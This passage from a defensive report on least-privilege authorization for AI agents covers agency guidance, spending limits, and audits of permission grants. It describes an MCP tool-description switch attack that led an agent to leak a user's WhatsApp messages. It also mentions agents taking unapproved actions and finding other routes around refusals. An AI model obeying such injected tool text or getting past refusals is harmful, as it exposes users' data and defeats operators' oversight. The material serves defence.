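The plan also has to specify which version of each tool the agent may use. The NSA describes a demonstration in which an MCP server showed a harmless tool description when the user installed it, then switched to a malicious one after its second use. It then got an agent to reveal the user's WhatsApp messages. A plan that named only the tool would have allowed both versions.

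Spending limits help when the other measures fail, because they cap the loss even if the hijacker's requests look normal. With a limit of $1,000 a day, a theft the company notices after three days costs at most $3,000. Enforcing one limit across several agents requires a shared counter, which adds about 40 ms to each payment if it runs on a remote service. Payments have to stop when the counter is unavailable, or the limit no longer holds. The same kind of counter can limit how many customer records an agent exports.

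### What do official bodies advise?

The five countries' agencies advise more caution than the break-even calculation implies. In May 2026, they advised organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They want a central policy decision service to verify every request, and each agent to prove its identity again before every privileged call. They put containing risk ahead of efficiency, but the Australian Signals Directorate doesn't estimate what the extra checks would cost. In the fifty-invoice job, checking every request remotely would cost $6,800 a month, as shown above, which is worth paying if a serious compromise is at all likely.

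The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published further advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI models took actions nobody had approved. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC recommends giving each agent its own identity and credentials limited to the task, short-lived where possible. It also advises organizations to count every key and logged-in session when assessing how much damage an agent could do, and to be able to stop the agent immediately. Formal guidance will replace this interim advice.

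NIST has moved more slowly. In August 2025, it proposed adapting its standard catalog of security controls to AI, including separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. In October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* still listed both agent versions as proposed. NIST renamed the project that month because an executive order requires US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

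NIST's separate concept paper on agent identity drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the Identiverse conference announcement *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NCCoE, the NIST center running the project, offers a summary of the comments and invites more, but it contains no finished guidance.

### Where do practitioners disagree?

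One dispute is whether a link should check with a central service or trust a token the agent carries. The six agencies' joint guidance favors the central service. Niyikiza considers it impractical to contact a server at every delegation. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that builds digital credentials, wants NIST to compare the security, scalability and overhead of ordinary OAuth delegation with those of credentials that carry the permissions themselves. Such a test would be useful because the existing timings come from different systems on different machines.

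Most pipelines could use both tokens and a central service. Tokens suit requests that cross several links or have to work offline. The central service is better for actions that would be harmful to allow after someone has withdrawn permission.

The official bodies also differ in emphasis on human approval. The Australian Signals Directorate wants it before any high-impact action, while NIST warns that frequent requests train people to click "allow" without thinking. A team can address both concerns if it keeps the list of high-impact actions short.

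Commenters on the NIST article raise a more basic objection. One argues that permissions control what an agent can reach but not what it does with that access. Another, from the identity project Atsign, says each bad practice was "the fastest way to get an agent working on a Friday afternoon", so guidance won't end the practice unless the safe method is also the easy one. Website comments are weak evidence, but the Atsign comment fits what developers said about the work of writing narrow rules.

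### How can a team tell that a grant is the wrong size?

Unused permissions are the clearest sign that a grant is too broad. The team can compare the agent's permissions with the log of what it did and remove those it didn't use. If an agent didn't use a permission in any of *n* runs, the team can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 / *n* of runs need it. If the permission goes unused in 100,000 runs, removing it should cause no more than about three wrong refusals per 100,000 runs, provided the work stays the same. A permission that the agent needs only for the year-end accounts will look unused in March, so the team could grant it temporarily each year-end instead of removing it entirely.

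A grant can also be too broad even when the agent uses all of it. Wagner (2026), in *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems*, retells a hypothetical example from Ken Huang. A quarterly audit agent starts with permission to read financial records and cloud costs and to write a summary. Over three months, its developers also let it read employees' pay, read from a tax filing service and send email. Each addition seems reasonable, but together they let the agent email salaries to an outsider. The team should therefore look for dangerous combinations of permissions, especially in an agent that can read private data, read text from strangers and send messages out.

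Other signs take only a few minutes to check. A job that finishes in 30 seconds doesn't need a token that lasts 24 hours. If several agents share a credential, it probably allows more than any one of them needs. A link that has refused nothing in 100,000 runs may have rules too loose to be useful. The team can test this by sending it a request for another customer's records.

Frequent wrong refusals suggest that a grant is too narrow. The team can review a sample of refusals and count how many requests were legitimate. It should also look for people sharing their passwords with the agent to get a job done, and for agents finding another way to do what was refused. If the agent asks for the same extra permission in nearly every run and the approver always agrees, that permission probably belongs in the task's ordinary grant.

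A sudden rise in refusals can also mean the checks are stopping an attack. The NSA wants logs that make authorization failures easy to detect, and those logs can help a team tell an attack from an overly strict rule. Refusals spread across many ordinary jobs suggest the rule is too strict. If the refusals all begin after the agent opens one supplier's invoice, the team should read the invoice before changing the rule.
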